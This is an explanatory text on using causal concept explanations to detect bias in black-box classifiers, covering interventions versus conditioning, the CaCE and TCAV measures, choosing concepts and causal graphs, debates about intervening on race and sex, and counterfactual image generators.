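# Using Causal Explanations to Find and Fix Bias in Black-Box Classifiers

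## Concepts, interventions and two meanings of bias

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of moles into benign and malignant, or loan applications into approved and rejected. A *black-box classifier* is one that an outsider can query but not read, because its owner keeps it closed or because its workings consist of millions of learned numbers with no obvious meaning. Nobody can check line by line whether such a program bases its decisions on the wrong features, which is a common problem. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) cites skin-cancer classifiers that rely on skin markings or band-aids in the picture rather than on the lesion, and brain-disease models that rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site.

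Auditors can use causal concept explanations to find such dependences from outside the classifier. The auditor picks a property of the input that a person can name, such as gray hair, a religious affiliation or a ruler lying next to a mole, then changes that property, together with anything that depends on it, and checks whether the decision changes. Such a property is called a *concept*, and the concepts available to an explanation are its *vocabulary*. Query access can be enough. *OCCAM* (2026), a method for image classifiers, removes one concept from a photograph, submits the edited photograph and records the change in the prediction. Concepts are more practical to work with than raw pixels because a doctor can act on a finding about rulers but not on one about a single pixel.

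### From concepts to prediction

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph's pixels as the product of the objects in the scene, the background, the lighting, the angle and the camera. The pixels then determine the classifier's output, so a concept can affect the prediction only through the input (concepts → input → prediction). The link from input to prediction is the classifier, which the auditor can run as often as the budget allows, but nobody has equations for the real-world process that turns concepts into photographs or application letters.

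*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) writes the chain from concepts to prediction as two functions. The input is x = α(z, w), where z holds the concepts in the vocabulary and w holds everything else that shapes the input, such as the background of a portrait. The prediction is ŷ = h(x), where h is the black box. The framework also includes a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. For example, age makes gray hair more likely. The framework requires w to be independent of z, which is a real restriction. If age also affects skin texture, but skin texture is missing from the vocabulary, then changing age while holding w fixed produces the wrong edited photograph.

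The prediction ŷ needs to be represented separately from the true label y. Bjøru and colleagues trained a classifier to sort celebrity portraits into young and not young. A person's real age influences their hair and skin, which influence the photograph and, through it, the prediction. Graying the hair in a photograph may change the prediction, but it doesn't change the person's age. "Young" is therefore both a concept at the start of the causal chain and a prediction at the end, and the two can disagree because the classifier makes mistakes. For two portraits that the classifier had labelled young, adding glasses changed neither label, while gray hair was sufficient to turn the man's label to old. An auditor who mixes up y and ŷ will confuse this effect of gray hair on the classifier's prediction with how often gray hair goes with old age in people.

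### Selecting and setting

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether bicycles in a street scene affect a classifier's output. A simple method is to collect photographs with and without bicycles and compare the average outputs. Goyal, Shalit and Kim, in the first version of the CaCE paper (2019), warn that this conditions on the concept rather than intervening on it. Photographs with bicycles also tend to contain cars and roads, so the comparison mixes the effects of all three. *Conditioning* means selecting inputs that already have a certain value, while *intervening* means setting the value regardless of what it would otherwise have been. Setting a concept C to 1 is written do(C = 1).

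Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has a toy population in which the two give different answers. Three lines of a program generate it:

- exercise: X := U₁
- overweight: W := 0 if X = 1, otherwise U₂
- heart disease: H := 0 if X = 1, otherwise U₃

U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent coin tosses that come up 1 with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3. Half the population exercises, and exercise prevents both conditions. Without exercise, each condition occurs with probability 1/3, independently of the other, so the overall rate of heart disease is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among overweight people the rate is P(H = 1 | W = 1) = 1/3, because only people who don't exercise are overweight in this population. An intervention that makes everyone overweight replaces the line for W with W := 1 and leaves the other lines unchanged. The rate of heart disease stays at P(H = 1 | do(W = 1))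 = 1/6, since W does not occur in the line for H.

A program of this kind is a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and its own random term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*. In this example, exercise has arrows to overweight and heart disease, and there is no arrow between overweight and heart disease.

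The result changes if the arrow between exercise and weight is reversed. In the textbook's variant, weight affects exercise, and only overweight people exercise, half of them. The rate of heart disease is then 1/6 both among people who are already overweight and when everyone is made overweight. So comparing existing cases can sometimes replace an intervention, but whether it can depends on the causal graph, which is an assumption the auditor brings to the data.

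Explanations of a classifier can also mistake correlation for causation. Goyal and colleagues imagine training photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier good enough to recognise bicycles without using the cars. Editing out the cars would barely change its output for "bicycle", but an explanation based on correlation could still list "car" as a reason for that output.

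### What would have happened to this input

A rejected applicant wants to know whether this one decision would have been different. That is a counterfactual question, and it can't be answered by intervening on a population. To answer it, one infers the background conditions of the case, changes the concept, and then recomputes what follows.

Someone in the toy population who exercises and has neither condition would have had heart disease without exercise with probability 1/3. Their exercise implies U₁ = 1 but blocks the influence of U₃, so their good health gives no information about U₃, which is still 1 with probability 1/3. Setting X := 0 makes H equal to U₃. For a person who is overweight and has heart disease, the background is fully known, because these facts imply U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = 1. Setting W := 0 leaves H at 1, so losing weight would not have prevented this person's heart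 disease, but exercising would have, because setting X := 1 changes H to 0.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure becomes an ordinary intervention without the inference step, and plain conditioning if the concept isn't changed. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) describes the version for images, which recovers the random term from the photograph and its known concepts, alters the concept, and generates the photograph again with the same random term. The result is a *counterfactual input*, ideally the same face in the same pose and light, but with gray hair. The auditor has to check separately whether the image generator made this change without also altering the face.

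### The concept effect

Goyal and colleagues turn such comparisons into one number for a whole classifier. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), a classifier f and an image I, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E stands for the average over images. If f(I) is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, an effect of 0.2 means that switching the concept on raises this probability by 20 percentage points on average. Medical statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect, with a drug in place of the concept and a patient's health in place of the output.

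The auditor chooses which images the formula averages over, for example only those the classifier gets wrong, and the result applies to that set. The definition assumes that C can change while the other concepts stay fixed, which fails for concepts that exclude one another. If other concepts depend on C, the auditor must decide whether to let them change with it, which gives the total effect, or hold them fixed, which gives the direct effect.

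To show why the do-notation is needed, Goyal and colleagues built a dataset in which each image contains a single bar. The bar's orientation (horizontal or vertical) is the class, and its colour (red or green) is the concept. Because the experimenters draw the bars, they can recolour every test image while keeping position and width fixed, and compute the effect of colour exactly. They compared this effect with the score from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate a network layer's activity on examples of a concept from its activity on random examples, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the direction of the concept. The score for a class is the share of that class's inputs for which a small step in this direction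 raises the class's output.

With colours balanced across the classes, both measures gave colour no importance. Then the experimenters made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training data, the network still learned to classify by orientation alone. It made the same prediction for two images that differed only in colour, so the true effect of colour was 0, but the TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

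Further versions of the dataset varied the share of red bars. The table gives the true effect, the difference that comes from merely selecting red and green images, and the TCAV score.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True concept effect | Difference by conditioning | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
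| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.21 in the top row is explained by the different proportions of horizontal bars among the red and green ones. If the classes are equally large, a network that identifies orientation perfectly will classify 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones as horizontal. This produces a gap of 0.20 even though colour has no effect on the network's output. With the 90/10 split, the gap would be 0.80.

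TCAV's score is harder to explain. Goyal and colleagues say it is probably due to the correlation between colour and class. A plausible mechanism is that most red examples are also horizontal, so the direction that separates red from green partly separates horizontal from vertical. The formula may also contribute, because it counts only whether the output rises, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent response scores as high as a large one. The score was 1.0 for a network on which colour had no effect and 1.00 for a network on which it had an effect of 0.58, so an auditor who relied on it could not tell which network needed repair.

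Later work on real images supports this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept directions from linear classifiers can be highly accurate even when they depend on features that merely accompany the concept. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer network on images without any microscope artifact, so it cannot have learned to use one, and then audited it on datasets in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact climbed to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, and scores based on concept directions stayed high throughout. Their method, which estimates each concept's share while accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, put the artifact's share below 1% in the last two layers. Like TCAV, it needs access to the network's layers, which an auditor of a black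 box doesn't have, whereas the concept effect needs only outputs. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, still describe the usual link between concepts and outputs as correlational.

### Influence and unfairness

People use the word "bias" both for a concept effect, which is a fact about a classifier, and for the judgment that the effect is objectionable. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use it descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. They distinguish this from the normative sense of unfairness or discrimination, and say that whether a shift is inappropriate depends on the task.

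Their results show why the distinction matters. They had seven language models act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers, and edited one attribute of an application at a time. When they edited only religious affiliation, across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4.0 points more often when their résumés showed better Spanish. The two effects are nearly the same size, but religion has no bearing on whether a person repays a loan, whereas Spanish is a qualification for some jobs and irrelevant to others. More data would make both estimates more precise but would not settle which effect is unfair.

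Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, follow Kelly in defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. This definition covers both senses of the word, since a coin can be biased without any moral wrong. They reject the broader definition "deviation from a standard", which they take from Danks and London, because it would make every crime a bias. On their account, unequal treatment of groups is always a bias but only sometimes unfair. For example, a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green cards treats everyone alike and is worse as a result. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, also separate bias from discrimination, and object to the common implication that an unbiased model must be fair.

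That implication would mislead an auditor in both directions. A skin-cancer classifier that reacts to band-aids is biased in the descriptive sense, and this is a problem because it will miss cancers, whether or not it disadvantages any group. Conversely, a classifier may still disadvantage a group when the *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts decisions, has no direct effect. For example, stating an applicant's religion may have no effect on a lender's classifier that still responds to a *proxy* for religion, such as a surname.

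The auditor therefore measures a concept's influence before anyone decides whether it is acceptable. The auditor chooses the concepts and draws the causal graph, then produces inputs in which one concept has changed or, where editing is impossible, estimates the effect from existing inputs. The auditor then measures how much the decisions change, tests whether chance could explain the change, and traces a real effect to its source. If the influence is unacceptable, the developers retrain the classifier or correct its decisions, and the auditor measures again.

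## Choosing the concepts and drawing the causal graph

An audit can only find biases that involve concepts the auditor has listed. If the auditor of a skin-cancer classifier doesn't list rulers as a concept, no later step will show that the classifier reacts to them. The auditor also has to decide which concepts influence which others. Both choices depend partly on judgment and affect the audit's numerical results.

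### Where the concepts come from

Domain experts usually define the concepts, as Moreira, Bono and colleagues note in *DiConStruct* (2024). To explain a classifier that detects fraud in online shops, the paper uses six concepts, including suspicious device, high-speed ordering and good customer history. Fraud analysts already understand these terms and can act on findings about them. But experts tend to list what they already suspect. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias.

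Labels that come with a dataset save the experts' time. CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits, has 40 yes-or-no labels per image, such as smiling, glasses and gray hair. Bjøru and colleagues picked the ones that correlated most with the property each of their classifiers predicts. This is a reasonable way to catch a *shortcut*, a concept that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real task, because classifiers learn shortcuts from such correlations. However, the auditor inherits the dataset's list of concepts and its crude categories. For example, CelebA labels everyone as either young or not young. An image generator trained on that label may make a person near the border look younger even when the auditor sets it to keep age the same. If the classifier's decision then changes, the auditor may blame the wrong concept.

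A language model can propose the concepts to test. Arcuschin and colleagues sorted each of their datasets of applications into ten clusters of similar inputs and showed a language model three inputs from each cluster. The model listed attributes that might affect a decision and wrote instructions for adding each attribute to an input and for removing it. It was not shown the decisions of the models under audit. Some of the concepts it proposed had not been covered by earlier, hand-made audits, such as good Spanish in a résumé or a formal tone in a loan application. A quality check, also by a language model, discarded 42% of the candidates because the edits changed more than the intended concept. A single run can also miss a bias. In five runs auditing one model on loan applications, a gender bias turned up every time, but a bias towards proficient English turned up only four times. A concept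 that the language model never proposes goes untested unless a person adds it.

Automatic concept discovery does not rely on anyone's guesses. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues train an image generator with a few internal on-off switches, and reward it when the switches have a large causal influence on the classifier's output. For a classifier of the letters A to F, the training produced switches for a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. The classifier labels an E without its bottom stroke as an F, an E without its middle stroke as a C, and an E with a right stroke as a B.

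A concept can have a large influence without being meaningful. A switch that replaces the whole E with a D has a huge effect but explains nothing, so Tran and colleagues penalise switches that alter many pixels. People still have to look at each discovered concept and name it, which will be harder for faces than for letters. Yeh and colleagues' discovery method searches the inner layers of a network, which the auditor of a black box can't access.

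### Whether the concepts suffice

A vocabulary is *complete* if its concepts are enough to predict what the classifier will output. Yeh and colleagues measure completeness with the score

η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random).

A_model is the classifier's accuracy, A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone, and A_random is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is 1 if the concepts contain all the information behind the classifier's accuracy, and 0 if they are no better than guessing. For a black box, Moreira and colleagues replace the true labels with the classifier's own outputs. The score then reduces to how accurately a model can predict those outputs from the concepts.

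With one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the auditor doesn't even need to train a model. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives the formula

S = ½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ),

where the prediction h and the concept c are each either +1 or −1, and the sum runs over both values ℓ of the concept. This equals the accuracy of guessing the classifier's more common decision, separately for inputs with and without the concept. Suppose that 20% of portraits show gray hair, and that the classifier labels 90% of these people old but only 10% of the others. The average of h is then 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other, so S = ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. That sounds high, but the classifier labels only 26% of all the people old, so always guessing "young" would be right 74% of the time.

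Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the classifier outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts are present. The full set has a completeness of 1, but if any one concept is removed, the rest predict the output no better than chance and completeness drops to 0. Each concept is uncorrelated with the output, so an auditor who screened them one at a time by correlation would discard them all.

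High completeness does not show that the classifier uses the concepts, because they may only correlate with its decisions rather than cause them. In the coloured-bar dataset with the 90/10 split, colour alone would predict 90% of the network's outputs, although the network ignored it. A low score does show that a concept is missing or too coarse.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, suggest a way to estimate how much information the concepts leave out. They first predict the labels from the concepts, then train an unrestricted network on the errors that remain. The gain in accuracy measures this missing information. An auditor could do the same with a black box's outputs in place of the labels, and look through the inputs with the largest errors for hints about the missing concept.

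Bjøru and colleagues advise against including only concepts that ought to matter, such as income for a loan or the outline of a mole, because this can hide unexpected and unwanted behaviour. For example, the job description in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring task did not mention languages, so an expert listing the relevant qualifications would have had no reason to include Spanish.

Leaving out a concept can also distort the measured effects of the others. Suppose doctors who photograph moles next to a ruler usually mark the skin with ink as well. If the vocabulary includes rulers but not ink, an image generator trained on these photographs may add both whenever the auditor asks for a ruler. The auditor would then attribute to rulers an effect that is partly or wholly due to ink.

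Every additional concept needs labels and a place in the causal graph, and doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and CelebA's 40 have about a trillion. Bjøru and colleagues suggest starting with a larger set and using quick importance scores to decide which concepts to keep.

### Drawing the arrows

In every causal graph in an audit, the prediction never causes a concept, because the concepts already had their values when the classifier received the input. Moreira and colleagues exclude any graph with an arrow from the classifier's score to a concept. A rejected loan may well damage an applicant's finances, but the damage will appear in the next application.

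The arrows between concepts can come from experts or from causal discovery algorithms, which infer a graph from data. Moreira and colleagues used three such algorithms:

- PC tests whether two concepts remain correlated after accounting for others, and removes the link between them if they don't.
- ICA-LiNGAM assumes linear relationships and random terms that don't follow a bell curve, which is enough to work out the directions.
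- NO TEARS looks for the graph that best fits the data, subject to a mathematical constraint that rules out loops.

All three only arrange the concepts they receive. Moreira and colleagues stress that causal discovery can't make up for an incomplete vocabulary.

Without strong assumptions, data often can't show which way an arrow should point. If two concepts correlate, either may influence the other, or something else may influence both. Bjøru and colleagues therefore used software that finds dependent pairs in the data and asks an expert for the likelier direction, with a language model as the expert. This takes little effort and works for easy cases, such as age affecting hair colour. In harder cases, the language model's answer is another assumption that someone should check.

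The arrow from gender to smiling was one of the harder cases, and Bjøru and colleagues concede that it may not represent a true causal process. If society's expectations of men and women affect how often they smile, the arrow is a reasonable abbreviation for a longer causal chain, and smiling is a *mediator*, a concept through which another concept exerts part of its effect. But if the correlation comes from how the photographs were selected, the arrow should be removed. Keeping it means that changing a person's gender will sometimes change their smile too, and that the classifier's reaction to the smile counts as part of the effect of gender. Bjøru and colleagues kept this arrow and a similar one from gender to makeup.

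They made the opposite choice for age and gender, which are also correlated in CelebA. They judged this correlation spurious and made the two independent in the graph. A classifier trained on these photographs may have learned to use gender as a clue to age. With no arrow between the two, the auditor can test for this by changing the gender, leaving the age alone and seeing whether the prediction changes. If the graph had an arrow from gender to age, changing the gender would also make some faces older or younger, and the classifier's use of gender would look partly like a correct response to age.

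Bjøru and colleagues' models also assume that no hidden factor influences two concepts at once. Bahadori and Heckerman drop a related assumption, that no hidden factor influences both a concept's label and the input. In a dataset of bird photographs with 312 labelled concepts, they predicted each concept once from the photograph and once from the bird's class. The photograph gave the better prediction for 112 concepts. This may be noise, or hidden context unrelated to the class may affect both the photograph and the concept label. Their experiments with synthetic data confirm that more data of the same kind would not remove bias from such context.

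The vocabulary also determines how much of an effect counts as direct. If "young" is the only concept, its whole effect on the classifier is direct. If the vocabulary also includes gray hair and glasses, part of the effect goes through them. If it includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect of "young" is zero, even though the classifier is the same. The total effect is the same in all three graphs, so Bjøru and colleagues consider it the more consistent measure. A direct effect means little unless the auditor also reports which mediators are in the graph.

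### What each level of causal knowledge permits

A graph shows that age and gender influence gray hair, but not how they do so in a particular person. In Bjøru and colleagues' example, age and gender each have two values, so there are four kinds of people. A rule for gray hair assigns "yes" or "no" to each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and a person's random term determines which rule applies to them. A third yes-or-no cause would raise the number of rules to 2⁸ = 256.

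Bjøru and colleagues gave eleven of the rules a probability of zero. For example, they excluded rules under which people have gray hair when young and lose it when old. These five remain:

| Rule | Young woman | Old woman | Young man | Old man | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gray | no | no | no | no | 0.774 |
| Gray if old and male | no | no | no | yes | 0.151 |
| Gray if old | no | yes | no | yes | 0.071 |
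| Gray if old or male | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.003 |
| Always gray | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.001 |

We can calculate the probability that a young woman without gray hair would have it if she were old. She can't have the rule "always gray", and the remaining rules have a total probability of 0.999. She would turn gray under "gray if old" and "gray if old or male", so the probability is (0.071 + 0.003) / 0.999 ≈ 0.074. A young man without gray hair can't have "always gray" or "gray if old or male", which leaves a total of 0.996. He would turn gray under "gray if old and male" and "gray if old", so his probability is (0.151 + 0.071) / 0.996 ≈ 0.223.

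A structural causal model like this one, with every function and probability filled in, is *fully specified* and gives an exact answer to every counterfactual question. But data can't prove it right. The data contain only the rate of gray hair in each group, which in this model is 0.1% for young women, 7.5% for old women, 0.4% for young men and 22.6% for old men, and many other probability distributions over the 16 rules produce the same four rates. The rates also describe celebrity portraits rather than people in general, since about three quarters of the population in the model would never turn gray. Bjøru and colleagues note that someone who knows more about hair could rebalance the probabilities.

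A *partially specified* model leaves the probabilities of the rules open and gives an interval that covers every possibility compatible with the data. For the young woman without gray hair, the interval runs only from about 0.074 to 0.075. It can be much wider for one of the rare young women who do have gray hair, if the question is whether she would still have it if she were old. According to the table she certainly would, because only "always gray" fits her. If the auditor allows all 16 rules, however, her rule might be "gray if young and female", and the other probabilities could be adjusted slightly to keep all four rates the same. The interval then runs from 0 to 1. Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare observations, two fully specified models that both fit the data may give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. Partial knowledge can narrow the interval a lot. For example,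 if the auditor assumes only that nobody loses gray hair by getting older, the interval shrinks to exactly 1.

A *causal Bayesian network* has a graph and the probability of each concept given its direct causes, but no rules for individuals. An auditor can use it to answer interventional questions, such as what share of women would have gray hair if all of them were old (7.5%), but not counterfactual ones, because it has no way to carry over what the auditor knows about a particular person.

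Bjøru and colleagues compared these options on questions about their face classifiers. One question was whether the classifier would label a young woman in a portrait as old if she were old. It still labelled an aged version of her face young unless the edit also added gray hair or glasses, so the answer depends on how likely she would be to have either in old age.

| Question | Fully specified model | Interval from partially specified model | Concepts treated as independent |
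|---|---|---|---|
| Would the classifier label this woman old if she were old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| Would it label young people old if they were old? | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Would it label young women attractive if they wore makeup? | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The second and third questions are about people who currently have the opposite label. In every row, the figure for independent concepts lies outside the interval, so ignoring the arrows caused a larger error than not knowing the rules. For the woman in the first row, a causal Bayesian network gave 0.137 for the nearest interventional question. The network draws new values for gray hair and glasses without using the fact that she currently has neither.

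### Can an auditor change race or sex?

Everything so far assumes that an auditor can change a concept and keep the rest of the model as it is. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that this makes sense for race and sex. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection, which they go on to reject, roughly as follows:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
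2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is *modular*, meaning that one can intervene on it alone and trace the resulting effects to it.
3. Race is socially constructed, so it is not modular.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise matches common practice. In a well-known experiment that Mossé and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. In 2020, the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to sex, using a test that changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

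The second premise, which comes from the way causal models work, is that each arrow in the graph is a separate mechanism that one can alter without disturbing the others. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. The usual causal graph has one arrow from sex to admission and a second path from sex through choice of department to admission. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst relies on the premise and changes the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

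Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the third premise by distinguishing causes from constituents. Believing in the resurrection is part of what being Catholic is, not an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex is as a social status, so sex would mean something different if women and men chose mathematics equally often. They compare the intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, after which what remains is no longer water.

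They also argue that a trait that could be switched on its own would be the wrong thing to study. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes, it would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes don't affect a person's place in society.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem is conceptual rather than practical. Researchers can change the signs of race, as Murphy did with white makeup in a 1984 comedy sketch. But these signs affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two candidates who differ in them are not otherwise identical. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that counterfactual approaches to fairness may require an incoherent theory of what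 race is.

The usual reply is that audits don't need to change race itself. Mossé and colleagues describe three versions of this reply. Greiner and Rubin focus on the perception of race, Weinberger on signals of race, and Sen and Wasow on its separate components. The reply fits classifiers especially well. A text classifier receives only signals, such as a name, a pronoun or the mention of a church, and the auditor can change any of them. The objection doesn't affect the factual question of whether a new name changes the classifier's decision.

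The dispute is about whether the answer amounts to a finding of discrimination. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) challenges the common practice of treating it as one, and argues that a test for discrimination also needs a sociological theory of race and a normative theory of fair treatment.

Mossé and colleagues answer the objection by modelling race at two levels. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue while leaving it crimson, but red is still a cause. In the same way, race is a high-level description of features such as names, education and social norms, and changing race means changing some of those features. The analyst must state which features count as part of race, and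 others can then dispute the list. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead avoids assuming modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the causal mechanisms intact and explain a change in a variable's value by a change in background conditions.

Auditors can also check a condition from a relaxed version of the two-level account, in which researchers can speak of a single high-level effect if the effects of almost all the low-level features are close to their average. Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring audit included several ways of signalling gender, such as swapping pronouns or changing "Neil" to "Neila". For GPT-4.1, the three signals with a reported effect favoured women by 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 percentage points, so it seems fair to speak of one effect of gender. For Claude Sonnet 4, the four reported effects also favoured women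 but ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points. Some of that spread may be chance, but an auditor would do better to report each signal separately.

The objection is strongest against an audit that finds no direct effect and declares the classifier fair. Suppose a university's classifier ignores an applicant's stated sex but marks down applicants to departments that women tend to choose. The direct effect of sex is zero when the department is held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the classifier may still be acting on part of what sex is, and that only a moral argument can settle whether this is wrong.

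## Producing inputs in which one concept has changed

After choosing the concepts and drawing the causal graph, the auditor needs inputs in which one concept has changed, such as the same loan application with more years of education or the same portrait with gray hair. Unintended changes to an input can also affect the classifier's output, so a bad edit can lead to a false finding of bias or hide a real bias.

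### Changing a table

Tables are the easiest case because their columns are often concepts already. Suppose a lender's classifier receives an applicant's years of education and yearly income, and the auditor's causal model contains the line

income := 20,000 + 2,000 × education + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects income. An applicant with 12 years of education earns 50,000. To find out how the classifier would have treated this person with 16 years of education, the auditor takes three steps:

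1. Infer the random term. The formula without U gives 44,000, so U = 6,000 for this applicant.
2. Set education to 16.
3. Recompute every column that depends on education, keeping U the same. Income becomes 20,000 + 32,000 + 6,000 = 58,000.

Submitting 16 years of education with an income of 58,000 shows the total effect of education on this decision, while keeping the old income shows only the direct effect.

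Bjøru and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Galhotra and colleagues. Its causal model can also include concepts that the classifier doesn't receive as inputs. If the table has no column for sex, the auditor can still change sex in the causal model and recompute the columns that depend on it, such as occupation. Edited rows don't have the blurred pixels or clumsy sentences that edited images and text can have, so the main source of error is the causal model. The method only works if people can interpret the columns, so it can't be used on pixels.

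### Redrawing an image

Nobody can write down a formula that turns concepts into a photograph, so neural networks take its place. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, follow the same three steps:

1. An encoder receives the photograph and its concept values, and infers a code for what the concepts leave out, such as the pose and the background.
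2. The auditor sets the concept to its new value in the causal model, which updates the concepts that depend on it.
3. A generator draws a new photograph from the old code and the new concept values.

Without the update in the second step, changing the gender in an image of a bearded man produces a woman with a beard. That image is right for measuring the direct effect of gender, but not the total effect. However, the generator was probably trained on few such faces and may draw them badly.

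The causal model often gives only probabilities for the dependent concepts, so changing one concept can require several images. For the young woman from the previous section, Bjøru and colleagues needed four aged portraits, one for each combination of gray hair and glasses. The 0.121 in the earlier table is the total probability of the three combinations that the classifier labelled old.

Bjøru and colleagues use StarGAN as their generator. Its inputs are the new concept values and the whole photograph, rather than a separate code for the information the concepts leave out. It is trained to replace the old values while changing little else. They acknowledge that using the whole photograph violates their requirement that the remaining information be independent of the concepts, since the photograph still shows the old values. They relied on looking at the results to check that the replacement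 worked.

### Autoencoders and GANs

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from that code, but the reconstruction tends to blur details. A hierarchical VAE keeps more detail by using several layers of codes. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. This training makes the images sharp, but it doesn't by itself keep an edited face close to the original.

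Melistas and colleagues compared the three on 64 × 64-pixel CelebA portraits, using a causal graph over age, gender, beard and baldness. They trained a separate classifier for each concept to check whether an edit had worked. The table gives these classifiers' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses the intended value or detects it where it shouldn't be.

| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
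|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distance from the original after redrawing without any change (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| F1 for age after changing age | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| F1 for gender after changing gender | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| F1 for beard after changing beard | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| F1 for baldness after changing baldness | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Distance of the edited images from real ones as a group (lower is better) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |

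The GAN's images were the most realistic as a group, even though it altered people's faces and backgrounds, so an auditor can't choose a generator by how real its images look. Melistas and colleagues also tested whether each generator could shrink the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities) in brain scans. The hierarchical VAE did, the plain VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) also found that a hierarchical VAE preserved three-dimensional scans best, even after ten rounds of redrawing, and that GANs did worst.

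On the portraits, the hierarchical VAE at first produced images that did not match the requested concept values, and Melistas and colleagues had to train it further, using concept classifiers to penalise failed edits. Even then, it did not work at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels.

### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. To edit a photograph, one can run the steps backwards to add noise, then run them forwards with a changed concept. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) argues that this contradicts the idea of a counterfactual, because the noise erases the individual details that the edit should keep.

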